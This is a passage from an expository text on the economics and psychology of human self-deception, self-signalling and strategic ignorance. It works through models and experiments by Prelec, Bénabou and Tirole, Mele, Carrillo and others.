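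Prelec and Bodner also examine how the meaning of a lapse changes with the agent's standards. They describe two men, Tom and Harry, who are each offered a casual sexual encounter. The temptation each man feels is the sum of a stable inclination and the attraction of the moment. Each component can take any value from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and neither man can tell how much of the temptation is due to which. Tom cares about what his inclination is. Harry cares only about how often he will give in. On these assumptions, we can work out what each would conclude:

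| Gives in when temptation exceeds | Share of occasions on which he gives in | Tom's estimate of his inclination | Harry's forecast of how often he will give in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 in 8 | 0.17 if he resists, 0.55 if he gives in | 67% if he resists, 90% if he gives in |
| 1.5 | 1 in 8 | 0.45 if he resists, 0.83 if he gives in | 10% if he resists, 33% if he gives in |

Before he chooses, Tom's estimate is 0.5. If his standards are high, resisting barely improves his opinion of himself, but a single lapse lowers it sharply. Prelec and Bodner see this as a logic of compulsion, in which people keep to a norm mainly because they fear what breaking it would show. A compulsive hand-washer is convinced that his hands are dirty if he doesn't wash them, but washing doesn't convince him that they are clean. Harry is better off with high standards, because even after a lapse he expects to give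 in only a third of the time.

Full awareness can also push people toward ever stricter behaviour. Suppose the smoker could carry an open packet all day without touching it, and doing so had an outcome utility of −2 if she is strong and −11 if she is weak. A weak person wouldn't do this even if it proved her strong, because −11 + 10 is below zero. A strong person would, because −2 + 10 = 8, which is more than the 7 she gets by merely abstaining. Once strong people carry packets, abstaining alone is no longer a sign of strength, and weak people go back to smoking.

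The model offers another reason why people make resolutions and break them. Suppose the weak smoker decides on Monday about Tuesday and discounts Tuesday's discomfort by a β of 0.6, so that it is worth −3.6 to her. She doesn't discount the good news about herself, because she enjoys it on Monday. Even if everyone resolves to abstain, so that she learns nothing from resolving, she keeps a belief of 0.5, which is worth 5. She would lose all 5 if she admitted that she means to smoke. Because this loss is larger than 3.6, she always resolves to abstain, but on Tuesday she abstains only two times out of three. As Prelec and Bodner say, she has to be naive about the reversal for her resolution to reassure her.

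A small chance of having to act should have the same effect as a delay. In experiments on charity, Bodner asked people to pledge money they would have to give only if called upon. Those who thought they weren't altruistic enough were especially sensitive to the odds, and pledged relatively more when they were unlikely to have to pay.

### Saying what one doesn't believe

People can also signal to themselves with words. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec recall a doctoral student who announced over sherry that she would finish her dissertation within the year. She had nothing to show for about six years in the programme. When a friend told her with a smile that she would never finish, she threw her sherry in his face.

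To explain such incidents, they distinguish three levels of belief. Deep belief drives what a person does, including what she says, and is largely hidden from her. Stated belief is what her words or actions express. Experienced belief is what she concludes from having said or done it, and it determines how she feels. A person attempts self-deception when her stated belief doesn't match her deep belief, and she succeeds to the extent that her experienced belief matches her stated belief. For example, a weak smoker who abstains always succeeds if she takes her actions at face value, because her experienced belief in her strength is then 1. If she takes into account her motive for abstaining, it is 0.6.

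The student may have taken her own words at face value. Or she may have had a good idea of her real chances of finishing and felt she had to promise anyway. In that case, the promise gave her little comfort, but she would have fully believed herself if she had said "I won't finish." Mijović-Prelec and Prelec compare this second state to political conformity, where people repeat the official line without believing it because departing from it would be so revealing. They think the remaining doubt may be why self-deceived people are so touchy.

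### Cold water and healthy hearts

The best-known experiment on self-signalling came before the model. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 students to hold a forearm in cold circulating water for as long as they could stand it. They then told the students that doctors could detect an inborn, life-shortening heart condition from how exercise changes a person's tolerance for cold. They told some students that tolerance rises after exercise in people with healthy hearts, and others that it falls. Both groups exercised briefly and put their arms back in the water.

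Most students' tolerance changed in whichever direction meant a healthy heart. According to the Stanford University News Service, most also denied consciously trying to change it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec add that a significant minority admitted trying, and that these students were pessimistic about their hearts.

Because the two groups heard opposite stories, exercise and familiarity with the water can't explain why tolerance changed in the favourable direction in both. The students also couldn't have thought that holding out longer would improve their hearts, since they had learned that the condition was inborn. The experiment is therefore good evidence that what an action would reveal can affect how people perform it, but weaker evidence that the students were trying to deceive themselves. A student who already assumed that her heart was healthy might have expected the water to hurt less,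 and that expectation can itself reduce pain. The denials are also hard to interpret, because someone who has knowingly cheated on a medical test may not want to admit it.

The minority who admitted trying to produce the good sign fit the model well. They produced the sign and then discounted it, as people who know their own motive would.

In a second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 students one of two theories about which voters decide elections. Under one theory, a student could imagine that her voting would induce like-minded people to vote too. More students said they would vote under that theory, although their own vote had the same causal effect under both. This also shows people choosing an action for what it indicates, in this case about what others will do rather than about themselves.

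A later paper, *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman, 2010), reports four experiments in which participants tracked dots on a screen. The researchers told them to go as fast as they could, and said that speed indicated either above-average or below-average intelligence. Participants deceived themselves only when the feedback on their performance used vague terms rather than precise figures. This supports the idea that self-deception requires enough ambiguity for a person to treat what she did on purpose as something she merely observed.

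Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe work by Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch that found signs of self-signalling in shopping. People would pay relatively more for a virtuous item, such as apples, when the other options included a vice, such as cookies, and relatively more for a vice when all the options were vices. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, cookies on the menu make choosing an apple less attractive, because resisting them takes effort. In a self-signalling model, cookies can make choosing an apple more attractive, because people can take credit for choosing an apple over a cookie but not over a pear.

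*Causality and Self-Signaling in Economic Games* extends the idea to groups and suggests that players may cooperate partly because of what they learn about themselves by doing so.

### Guessing first and looking afterwards

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec wanted to show that they could produce self-deception repeatedly, with money as the only incentive, and that people would deceive themselves even when it cost them money. They asked 85 Princeton students who were unfamiliar with Korean characters to classify each of 100 characters as more "male-like" or more "female-like". The students earned 2 cents whenever they agreed with the majority of an earlier group, but got no feedback until the end.

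The students then saw the same characters in a new order. This time, they guessed whether each character would be male or female before seeing it, then classified it once it appeared. They earned 2 cents for each correct guess and 2 cents for each correct classification. The guesses were pure chance, but a student who had guessed "male" and then saw a rather feminine character could avoid admitting a mistake by deciding that it looked male after all.

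There was also a $40 bonus for the top three students. In one group it depended on how accurately they classified the characters, and in the other on how accurately they guessed. Changing a classification to match a guess couldn't make the guess any more accurate, but it could make a student feel closer to winning. The model therefore predicts more of these changes in the group with a bonus for guessing. The percentages of trials were:

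| Bonus for accurate | Same answer throughout | Changed classification to match guess | Changed classification although guess had matched it | Kept classification and admitted wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 42.2 | 18.3 | 11.7 | 27.8 |
| Guessing | 43.8 | 23.4 | 8.6 | 24.3 |

Students changed their answers toward their guesses more often than away from them, by 6.6 percentage points with a bonus for classification and 14.8 with a bonus for guessing. Inconsistency alone would have produced about as many changes in each direction. In tests on each student separately, 53 per cent of the classification-bonus group and 73 per cent of the guessing-bonus group showed a significant pull toward their guesses.

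Carelessness doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because they changed their classifications about equally often, on 30 and 32 per cent of trials. But students in the second group had only 2 cents at stake when they classified a character, so some may have repeated their guess to save effort, not because they wanted to believe it. The experiment also had no group without a bonus, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from students fooling themselves more when guesses mattered, and how much came from students looking harder when classifications mattered.

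Mijović-Prelec and Prelec also looked for signs of the two kinds of self-deception. They divided the students into 35 with no significant pull toward their guesses, 20 with a moderate pull and 30 with a strong one. The three groups confirmed their guesses 53, 63 and 76 per cent of the time. Students in the moderate group became more confident after confirming a guess. Students in the strong group didn't, but they lost some confidence when they admitted a guess was wrong. Across all the students, confirming a guess raised confidence most among those who did so about 65 per cent of the time.

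Their explanation is that a student can believe she guessed slightly better than chance, but not that she was right three times in four. Students with a strong pull would then be making claims they don't believe. In the model, this can be worth doing. Suppose a correct guess is worth 5 to a student and a correct classification 1, with λ at 1. She has guessed "male", but deep down she is sure that the character is female. If she always confirms her guesses and knows it, she learns nothing from calling the character male, so she still thinks there is an even chance that it is. If it is male, both her answers are right, so this hope is worth half of 6, or 3. If she calls it female, she gets 1 for being right and 1 for knowing she is right, but gives up hope that her guess was correct. That totals only 2, so she calls it male.

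The strong group confirmed their guesses quickly, which suggests that they weren't searching the character for masculine features. But we would also expect quick answers and no gain in confidence from students who were repeating their guesses to save effort. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that this group had been the most accurate in the first phase, at 66.2 per cent, so they weren't careless. In the second phase their accuracy fell to 62.8 per cent. At 2 cents a character, that cost them about 7 cents each, apart from any effect on their chance of the bonus, so they may have had little reason to keep trying. The researchers inferred awareness from how often students confirmed their guesses and didn't measure it directly. The evidence for two kinds of self-deception is therefore weaker than the evidence that guesses affected classifications.

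### Can anyone really deceive himself?

Philosophers have long found self-deception puzzling because deception seems to require two people. Mele (1998) sets out two puzzles in *Real Self-Deception*. The static puzzle is about the self-deceiver's state of mind. If a man deceives others into thinking he is well, he believes he is ill and they believe he isn't. If he deceives himself, it seems he must believe both. The dynamic puzzle is about how he comes to be deceived. To deceive himself deliberately, he would have to know what he was doing, and that knowledge should make the attempt fail.

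Mele's account of self-deception is deflationary. He argues that self-deception is usually just biased thinking set off by a desire, and needs no special machinery to explain it. A person deceives himself if his motives bias how he treats the evidence, this bias leads him to a false belief, and the evidence he has favours the opposite conclusion. He needn't ever have believed the truth or intended to mislead himself. In one of Mele's examples, a journal has rejected Don's article. Don reads the referees' comments hoping to find that they are wrong, and decides that the referees missed a subtle point. A few weeks later he rereads everything more calmly and sees that they were right.

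Mele supports this with an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who gave 75 women and 86 men an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but among the men, heavy consumers were no less convinced than light consumers. When the reported danger was modest, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. The women who were heavy consumers may have looked harder for flaws in the article, or read it less carefully. Either way, they could protect their hopes without first believing the article and then talking themselves out of it.

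Mele accepts that people can deceive themselves on purpose. A forgetful man could write in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day, knowing it to be false, and believe it when he reads it weeks later. But this is very different from the case of a husband who can't see that his wife is having an affair.

The cold-water experiment is harder to explain as biased thinking, because the students produced the evidence as well as misreading it. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of them believed they hadn't tried to change their tolerance but also unconsciously believed they had. Mele replies that the second belief isn't needed to explain their behavior. On his account, the students tried to change their tolerance because they wanted healthy hearts and thought a change would be a good sign. The same wish led them to believe that they weren't trying. He compares them to a woman who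 goes to law school to win her parents' love but thinks she is going only because she wants to be a lawyer. She can be wrong about her motive without unconsciously believing the truth about it.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that Mele's account requires motivation to do a great deal. To shift a student's tolerance in the right direction, some part of her must register both how long she would naturally have held out and how long she is pretending she can. Mele could answer that registering something isn't the same as believing it. He makes this point about an experiment in which Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played people recordings of voices. Some people failed to identify their own voice while their skin reacted as if they had recognised it. Mele points out that the body may react to a familiar voice before the person has any belief about whose it is, and that other researchers got similar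 reactions to the voices of acquaintances.

A stroke patient whom Mijović-Prelec and colleagues studied in 1994 comes closer to showing two beliefs at once. He seemed unaware of anything on his left. When the researchers asked him whether a target was present, he said no much faster when there was one on his left than when there was none at all. He seems to have stopped searching because he had found the target. This is better evidence than a skin reaction, because the speed and the denial belonged to the same voluntary answer. But his brain was damaged, and nothing suggests that he denied the targets because he wanted them not to be there.

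Mijović-Prelec and Prelec have three more general complaints about the deflationary view:

- It doesn't explain why self-deceived people get so upset when someone challenges them. Mele's account has room for this, since he allows that a man can believe his wife is faithful and also think there is a significant chance that he is wrong.
- It treats beliefs about oneself like any other biased beliefs, although someone who thinks the moon landing was a hoax isn't usually called self-deceived. But their own examples include a husband judging his wife's fidelity. They can fit him into the model only by treating his private reading of the evidence as the hidden characteristic.
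- It can't account for failed self-deception, because a bias that leaves beliefs unchanged is no bias at all. This seems too quick. Don could search the referees' comments for mistakes, skip the worst passages, and still find the rest too convincing to dismiss.

The two accounts are closer than the dispute suggests. An agent who takes her actions at face value doesn't know why she acted, which is what Mele says about the students in the cold water. Prelec and Bodner described this case in 2003 as a blind spot that involves no direct self-deception. The remaining dispute is whether to call deep belief a belief, given that it guides action but the person can't report it. The equations don't settle this, because they would apply equally well to one person deceiving another.

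The accounts differ more over people who allow for their own motive. In Mele's typical cases, the self-deceiver ends up believing what he wants to believe. In the self-signalling model, a person may act for years as if a flattering belief were true without ever coming to believe it, because she can't bear what she would learn about herself by stopping. To test this, researchers would need to find out what such people really expect. They could, for example, offer them bets, but betting is itself an action from which people could learn about themselves.

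### Why the interpreter might be kept in the dark

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that we hide our motives from ourselves to deceive others better, since a person who doesn't know she is lying won't sweat or look away. Mele thinks this idea works at least as well if she doesn't also believe the truth, because a hidden belief in it might still give her away.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec propose a different reason. One good day's work on a dissertation hardly changes the chance of finishing it, so a student has to reward herself for persisting long before she sees the result. If she could reward herself for good intentions, she could have the reward without the work. This is harder if her inner interpreter judges her only by what she does. The idea is speculative, but on this view her ignorance of her own type is useful, because if she already knew it, she would learn nothing about it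 from a day's work.

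## Information kept from oneself

In standard theory, ignorance is never useful, because free evidence can't hurt a rational agent (Good's theorem). The theorem holds only if the self who uses the evidence wants the same things as the self who gathers it, and a person with present bias can't count on that. Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, showed that such a person may refuse to learn about the harm she is doing herself, even when the information is free.

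### A harm she would rather not measure

Suppose the smoker's present bias β is 0.5, so she discounts everything that isn't immediate by half. A cigarette on Tuesday would give her 4 units of pleasure at once, and she expects it to do 9 units of harm later. On Tuesday she weighs the harm at 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, which is more than 4, so she abstains.

A free test would tell her whether the harm is 6 or 12, which are equally likely. If it is 12, she abstains as before. If it is 6, she counts it as only 3 on Tuesday, so she smokes. On Monday, the pleasure and the harm both lie ahead, so she discounts them equally and sees that cigarette as a net loss of 2. The test therefore has an even chance of leaving her worse off by 2 and otherwise changes nothing, so on Monday she would rather not take it.

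The test can hurt her only because uncertainty keeps her from smoking. If she expected a harm of 7, she would smoke without the test. The test could then change her behavior only by making her stop, and she would stop only if the harm turned out to be more than 8, which is twice the pleasure.

If she can still take the test on Tuesday, it gives her an even chance of being able to enjoy a cigarette with a harm of 6. On Tuesday she values that cigarette at 4 − 3 = 1, so the chance is worth a half. But she can't unlearn the result, and on each later day it will leave her worse off by 1 on average, which she discounts to a half on Tuesday. If she will face the same temptation on many more days, she is better off not taking the test, provided that she won't take it later anyway. If she expects to take it on Wednesday whatever she does on Tuesday, she may as well take it on Tuesday.

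The agent may therefore never look at the information or look at once, and either pattern can sustain itself. Never looking requires an open-ended future, because on a known last day she would have no later self to protect. In Carrillo and Mariotti's model, the agent can learn a little at a time, and in some equilibria she stops before she knows everything. Each of her selves is better off in any of these equilibria than in the one where she learns everything.

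People also avoid information so that they can indulge. *Strategic Self-Ignorance* reports an experiment in which 58 per cent of participants ignored free information about the calories in their restaurant-style meals. Ignorance led those at risk to eat significantly more. The paper's explanation is that people ignored the information to avoid guilt, although some of them may just not have been interested in calories.

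### Confidence worth protecting

The same reasoning applies to what a person knows about his own ability. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2001) consider someone deciding whether to attempt a task. The effort is immediate, the reward comes later, and his chance of success depends on his ability, which he doesn't know exactly. Present bias makes him give up on some tasks that he would earlier have wanted to finish, and a high opinion of his ability makes this less likely.

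A person who learns their true ability might avoid wasting effort on a hopeless task, but might also be discouraged from a hard task worth doing. Which effect matters more depends on how confident they already are. Someone who thinks too poorly of themselves to try has nothing to lose from feedback and will seek it eagerly. Someone certain that they are good enough has nothing to fear or gain from it. Only people in between, who are confident enough to try but not secure, have a reason to avoid feedback.

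Such people may even sabotage themselves, which psychologists call self-handicapping. In experiments, some participants have chosen to take a performance-impairing drug before an intelligence test. Similarly, a student who drinks the night before an exam will probably do worse, but he will learn little from a bad mark about how clever he is. Psychologists haven't settled whether people with high or low self-esteem do this more. Bénabou and Tirole think no simple answer exists, because a confident person has more to lose from bad news but is also less likely to receive it. They suggest measuring present bias instead, since people with more of it are more likely to handicap themselves in their model.

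### Forgetting bad news

People receive most bad news without asking for it, so they can't decide beforehand whether to hear it. They can still influence what they will remember. They can linger over praise, keep away from people who saw them fail, or start a quarrel that distracts them from the criticism. A character in Proust avoids looking at a chest of drawers because one drawer holds a flower from the early days of a love affair.

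Someone who knows he does this has to allow for it. Let q be the probability that he received no bad news, and λ the probability that he would remember bad news if he had received it. If he remembers none, the probability that there really was none is

r = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ))

If the chance of bad news was one-half and he forgets half of it, r is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two-thirds. r is 1 if he never forgets bad news, and equals q if he always forgets it, because he then learns nothing from having no bad memory.

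How much a person forgets and how far he trusts his memory depend on each other. Suppose a novelist has sent some chapters to an editor who replies only when she dislikes what she has read, which happens half the time. Finishing the book is worth 10 to him on average if she replies and 30 if she doesn't. Next month he will decide whether to write it, and the effort is equally likely to be 8 or 14 on the same scale. He gives later rewards half the weight of present effort (β = 0.5), so he will write only if the effort is less than half of what he then thinks the book is worth.

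A bad letter arrives. If he remembers it next month, he will value the book at half of 10 and write nothing. Today he would like himself to write if the effort is 8, because 10 is more than 8, but not if it is 14. Whether forgetting the letter would help depends on his habits:

- **He usually remembers such letters.** If he remembered none, he would be sure that none had come and would write even if the effort were 14. Forgetting would gain him 2 if the effort is 8 and lose him 4 if it is 14, so he is better off remembering.
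- **He always forgets such letters.** Remembering none would tell him nothing, so he would value the book at the average of 20, and write only if the effort were 8. Forgetting gains him 2 half the time and never costs him anything, so he forgets.

Either habit sustains itself, but they aren't equally good for him:

| | Average gain if he remembers | Average gain if he forgets |
|---|---|---|
| No letter came | 19 | 11 |
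| A letter came | 0 | 1 |
| Overall | 9.5 | 6 |

Forgetting helps the novelist a little when the news is bad but does him great harm when it is good, because he can't be sure the good news is real. Bénabou and Tirole call this kind of habit a "self-trap". He may be stuck in it even though each act of forgetting is sensible on its own. A person who chooses ignorance in advance weighs possible good news against bad, whereas the novelist decides whether to forget when he already knows the news is bad.

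Denial can also help the novelist. If the harder effort reduced his payoff by 16, he wouldn't make it even if he were sure that no letter had come, so distrusting his memory would do him no harm. Remembering would be worth 5.5 on average and forgetting 6. In Bénabou and Tirole's general result, denial tends to be worthwhile when tasks are very hard relative to a person's willpower, and harmful when tasks are only moderately hard and the person's present bias isn't severe. Charles Darwin apparently preferred to be honest with himself. He found that facts opposed to his results slipped his mind more easily than favourable ones, so he made a rule of writing the opposing facts down at once.

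Selective memory could also explain why most people think they are better than average. Bénabou and Tirole imagine a population in which two-thirds receive news that they lack ability, and three-quarters of those forget it. Five people in six then remember no bad news. By Bayes' rule, each of them puts the chance of being able at 0.4, above the true share of one-third. So a survey finding that 94 per cent of college professors rate themselves above their average colleague doesn't by itself prove that they reason badly.

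But errors in such a population must cancel out. Half of the people overrate their chance by 0.4, and a third, who are able, underrate it by 0.6. The strict version of the theory is therefore testable, and it doesn't fit the gym members studied by Carrera and colleagues, whose forecasts were much too high on average. Bénabou and Tirole also consider people who are only partly aware of their forgetting. If the man who forgets half his bad news thinks he forgets only a quarter, he puts the probability that his memory is right at 0.8 instead of two-thirds, and errors no longer have to cancel out. Their main results still hold as long as he isn't too naive about his forgetting.

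### Lapses as precedents

Many people set rules for themselves, such as jogging twice a week or smoking only after meals, though nobody punishes them for breaking these rules. In *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004), Bénabou and Tirole assume that people are unsure of their own willpower, and use this to explain why such rules have force.

People remember what they did better than how it felt, so a person may not know her own willpower even after feeling many cravings. In studies of painful medical procedures, patients' later ratings of the experience differ systematically from their reports at the time. A smoker who wants to know whether she can hold out today will therefore learn more from whether she smoked yesterday than from trying to recall how strong the craving was.

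Suppose she is trying not to smoke for a weekend. When the craving is at its worst, her β is either 0.8, which makes her strong, or 0.6, which makes her weak. She feels which it is in the afternoon but can't recall it the next morning. Each day can go in one of three ways:

- She smokes from breakfast, which brings 3 units of pleasure at once.
- She holds out until the afternoon and then gives in, which brings later benefits worth 4.
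- She abstains all day, which costs her 4 in craving that afternoon and brings later benefits worth 10.

On Sunday afternoon, she can gain an extra 6 in later benefits by enduring a craving of 4. If she is strong, she values those benefits at 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so she abstains. If she is weak, she values them at 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so she gives in.

At breakfast on Sunday, she multiplies the value of anything later by 0.6, however much willpower she will have in the afternoon. Trying not to smoke is worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 to her if she is strong enough to last the day and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 if she is too weak, while smoking at once is worth 3. She therefore tries only if she thinks she is more likely to be strong than weak.

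This gives her more reason to abstain on Saturday. If she gives in that afternoon, she will conclude that she is weak and smoke from breakfast on Sunday. Smoking from breakfast is worth 3 to her, and trying to abstain before giving in is worth 4, so a lapse on Saturday would leave her 1 worse off on Sunday. With that 1 included, the benefits of abstaining on Saturday weigh 0.6 × (6 + 1) = 4.2 even if she is weak. This is more than 4, so she abstains. She is keeping a personal rule, because each lapse would set a precedent. In Prelec and Bodner's model, she would abstain for diagnostic utility, the pleasure of good news about herself. Here she wants the good news because of how it will affect her behaviour on Sunday.

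The rule works this well only if she starts with enough confidence. Suppose she thinks she has a one-in-three chance of being strong. If she would always abstain on Saturday, even when weak, she would learn nothing from abstaining and would smoke on Sunday anyway. In equilibrium, she abstains on Saturday half the time if she is weak, so a day without cigarettes raises her confidence to one-half.

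The rule also depends on her remembering her lapses. If she would recall a lapse with probability λ, she values abstaining at 0.6 × (6 + λ) when she is weak, so λ must be at least two-thirds for the rule to hold. This may be why therapists find that patients who keep a record of their lapses have fewer of them. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that "one cigarette after each meal" is a better rule than "three a day" because a breach is easier to notice and remember. After a lapse, though, she has a reason to leave it out of her record.

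External control can weaken this mechanism. If someone takes her cigarettes away on Saturday, she will behave well but learn nothing about herself. If her confidence started at one-third, it will still be one-third on Sunday, and she will smoke from breakfast. Left to herself on Saturday, she might have gained enough confidence to try again. Bénabou and Tirole infer that children with very controlling parents may later depend on control. In their model, control still benefits people whose confidence is so low that they wouldn't have tried on their own.

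An experiment by Kirby and Guastello in 2001 tested whether people treat one choice as a precedent for others. For each participant, the researchers found a pair of payments that revealed present bias. He would take the smaller one today over the larger one in six days, but would wait for the larger one if both were further off. They then told him that he would face the same choice again in 10, 20, 30 and 40 days, and could choose differently each time. A third of the participants switched to the larger payment. When the researchers suggested that the present choice was the best indication of later ones, 46 per cent switched, but the sample was too small to show that the suggestion made a difference. People seem to link their choices, but they might do so without doubting their willpower, for example because seeing five payments together makes the total look larger.

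### When a rule becomes a compulsion

A sensible rule would allow exceptions. Suppose one afternoon in four is terrible, and the smoker loses 6.5 instead of 4 by abstaining then. The extra benefits are worth only 6, so even in a calm moment she would want to smoke on such an afternoon. She would like to follow the rule "no smoking except on terrible afternoons".

A person can follow a rule against smoking except on terrible afternoons if she will remember which afternoons were terrible. If she won't, the exception makes the rule ineffective. Suppose she starts out 70 per cent sure that she is strong-willed, and forgives any lapse because the afternoon may have been terrible. If she is in fact weak-willed, she will smoke on ordinary afternoons too, because doing so won't lower her confidence.

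A strict rule, under which she takes any lapse as proof of weakness, can survive, but it also binds her when she is strong. If she smokes on a terrible Saturday afternoon, she will think she is weak and smoke from breakfast on Sunday, which is worth 3. Trying on Sunday would be worth 5.5 on average, so she would lose a further 2.5 by lapsing. She therefore values abstaining now at 0.8 × (6 + 2.5) = 6.8, which is more than 6.5, so she abstains. An observer might think she cares too much about the future, although her bias is toward the present.

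Bénabou and Tirole think this is what happens to misers, workaholics and people with anorexia, who are so afraid of seeming weak to themselves that they treat every decision as a test. With more confidence, they could be somewhat more lenient with themselves. If the smoker were 95 per cent sure that she was strong, and expected to give in on a terrible afternoon, a lapse would lower her confidence only to 83 per cent, and she would try again on Sunday.

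This is speculative as an explanation of a serious illness. The model often allows several equilibria for the same person, so it can fit both strict and lenient behaviour. But it makes one distinctive prediction, that when excuses are easier to find, people with weak willpower should become laxer and people with strong willpower should become stricter. A theory in which excuses only reduce guilt would predict that both groups become laxer.

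### A planner that cannot see the craving

In *The Brain as a Hierarchical Organization* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2008), one part of the brain lacks information that another part has at that moment, whereas the novelist and the smoker lose information between one date and the next. The paper treats this as a principal–agent problem, in which an employer (the principal) must direct a worker (the agent) without knowing everything the worker knows. The principal here is a farsighted brain system, and the agent is an impulsive one that cares only about the present. Only the impulsive system knows how much consumption is worth right now.

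In a 2005 presentation of the model, a person lives for two periods, and the farsighted system wants the highest total of

[θ₁u(c₁) − n₁] + [θ₂u(c₂) − n₂]

where c is consumption in a period, n is hours worked, and θ is how strongly she values consumption at the time. In the first period, the impulsive system cares only about the first bracket. An hour of work pays for one unit of consumption, and she can save or borrow at interest.

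If the farsighted system knew θ₁, it would make her work as many hours as possible in the first period, because savings earn interest. It would let her consume more when θ₁ was high, but her hours in the first period wouldn't depend on how much she consumed then.

This plan fails when the farsighted system doesn't know θ₁. If hours are fixed, the impulsive system consumes as much as it can whether θ₁ is high or low, since the burden falls in the second period. To make it reveal θ₁, the farsighted system must attach an immediate burden to consumption, and the only one in the model is work.

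Suppose she can work at most ten hours today, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. An extra 4 units of consumption are worth 5 to her on a special day and 2 on an ordinary one, and paying for them later would take 4.4 hours of work. The farsighted system therefore wants her to have them only on special days. It can offer a choice between working ten hours with the extra consumption and slightly under eight hours without it. She works ten hours on a special day, because the extra consumption is worth more to her than the additional work, and stops early on an ordinary day, because it isn't.

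This rule wastes a little, because the two hours she skips on an ordinary day take 2.2 hours to make up later. But that loss of 0.2 is smaller than the 0.6 that would be lost on each special day if the farsighted system banned the extra consumption. In a 2006 version of the paper, the rule is "work more today if you want to consume more today". The second period needs no such rule, because there is no later period in which to make up skipped work and the budget ties consumption to work.

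People make such bargains with themselves, for example by allowing themselves an evening out if they finish a chapter. In the model, a person can control a motive this way without learning how strong it is. The rule only has to make the impulsive system's choice depend on that strength.

Brocas and Carrillo also study an impulsive system that exaggerates the value of consumption. The best rule then lets the person consume as much as they like up to a cap. Brocas and Carrillo also show that a person governed by the two systems is impatient, and less so over longer delays. They derive this without assuming any discounting, whereas the β–δ model assumes present bias.

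It is unclear how much of this describes real brains. The 2005 presentation cites neuroscientific evidence that brain systems conflict and have limited access to each other's information. But it labels as modelling choices, without evidence so far, the assumptions that the farsighted system is in charge and that the impulsive one holds the private information. Both assumptions are needed to derive the rule. *Resource allocation in the brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) uses a similar structure for a different problem, in which a coordinator divides limited resources among brain systems that have private information.

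### Hiding motives from other people

Ignorance might also help an agent deal with others. In *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), William von Hippel and Robert Trivers developed Trivers's idea that we hide our motives from ourselves to deceive others better. A person who believes her own false story avoids the deliberate liar's effort of suppressing the truth while keeping the story consistent. If someone finds her out, she can truthfully say she made a mistake, and may escape punishment. Like Mele, von Hippel and Trivers count biased thinking as self-deception, so by their definition she needn't also believe the truth.

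Critics doubt that self-deception gave our ancestors much advantage in deceiving others. In laboratory studies, people distinguish lies from truths only slightly better than chance, so an ordinary liar is already fairly safe. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that most of these studies involve trivial lies between strangers who can't question each other, whereas our ancestors lied to people who knew them well. A second objection is that false beliefs guide action as well as speech. A man who convinces himself that he is strong may impress his rivals, but he may also start a fight he loses.

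Bénabou and Tirole accept that believing in oneself may help to convince others, but they note that this can't easily explain why people spend time and effort supporting the morale of colleagues and employees. An employer has good reason to increase the confidence of someone he already employs if confidence helps people persevere, but little reason if it is useful only for impressing others.

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of the theory in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). Participants took an intelligence test, and some learned that they could later earn money by persuading others that they had done well. These participants became more confident about their results than the rest, and greater confidence made people more persuasive. This is good evidence that people inflate their beliefs about their ability when they have someone to convince. It is less direct evidence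 about hidden motives, because the participants were overestimating a test score rather than hiding an intention from themselves.

### Not looking at harm to others

A person can also hide a selfish motive by not finding out whom it hurts. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked participants to choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger or $5 for each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. Other participants chose between the same $6 and $5 for themselves, but didn't know which option gave the stranger $1 and which gave $5. Both arrangements were equally likely, and participants could click a button for free to find out which one they faced.

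Only a little over half of the participants clicked to see what the stranger would get. When the $6 option did leave the stranger with $1, fewer than four in ten chose the equal split. Many people who would have been generous if they had known the stranger's payoff apparently preferred not to know it.

The choices were anonymous, and no other participant could see who had declined to look, so fear of being judged doesn't easily explain the result. Several researchers have proposed that people stay ignorant to protect their opinion of themselves. But people who choose not to look know that they made that choice. The judge in the trial of executives of the energy company Enron told jurors to be sceptical of defendants who pleaded ignorance, and one might expect people to be as sceptical of themselves.

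We can answer this objection with a self-signalling model. Declining to look only has to be a better sign about a person's character than looking and then acting selfishly, even if it isn't a good one. Someone who clicks and then takes $6 at the stranger's expense learns that she is willing to hurt him for a dollar. If she doesn't click, she may be selfish, but she may also be incurious or in a hurry, so she can still doubt that she is selfish.

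Some participants are probably incurious or in a hurry. Zachary Grossman showed in 2014 that the share who stay ignorant depends heavily on the default. Far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose ignorance actively, instead of just not clicking. Inertia could explain this, but so could self-signalling, because ignorance is a worse sign when a person has to ask for it.

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combines the results of experiments of this kind with more than 6,500 participants. About 40 per cent avoided information that they could easily have had. Participants who could avoid it acted generously 15.6 percentage points less often than those who received it automatically. Those who chose to look were about 7 points more generous than those who received the information without asking, so people who look are probably kinder to begin with. We would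 expect this pattern if some people avoid information to excuse themselves, since people who would be generous only because the facts made them feel obliged would choose not to look. But some of the 15.6 points may reflect inattention, because a generous but inattentive person would also give less if she had to click to learn the facts.

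## How much people know about why they choose

In the self-signalling model, a person can learn how much willpower she has only by watching what she does. Most of us think we can also introspect, which means being directly aware of our own mental processes rather than inferring them from evidence that an onlooker could also use. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compares introspection to hearing a song in your head, and inference to realising that there must be one because you are humming. A person can describe her motives correctly either way, so an accurate report doesn't prove that she introspected.

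### Telling more than we can know

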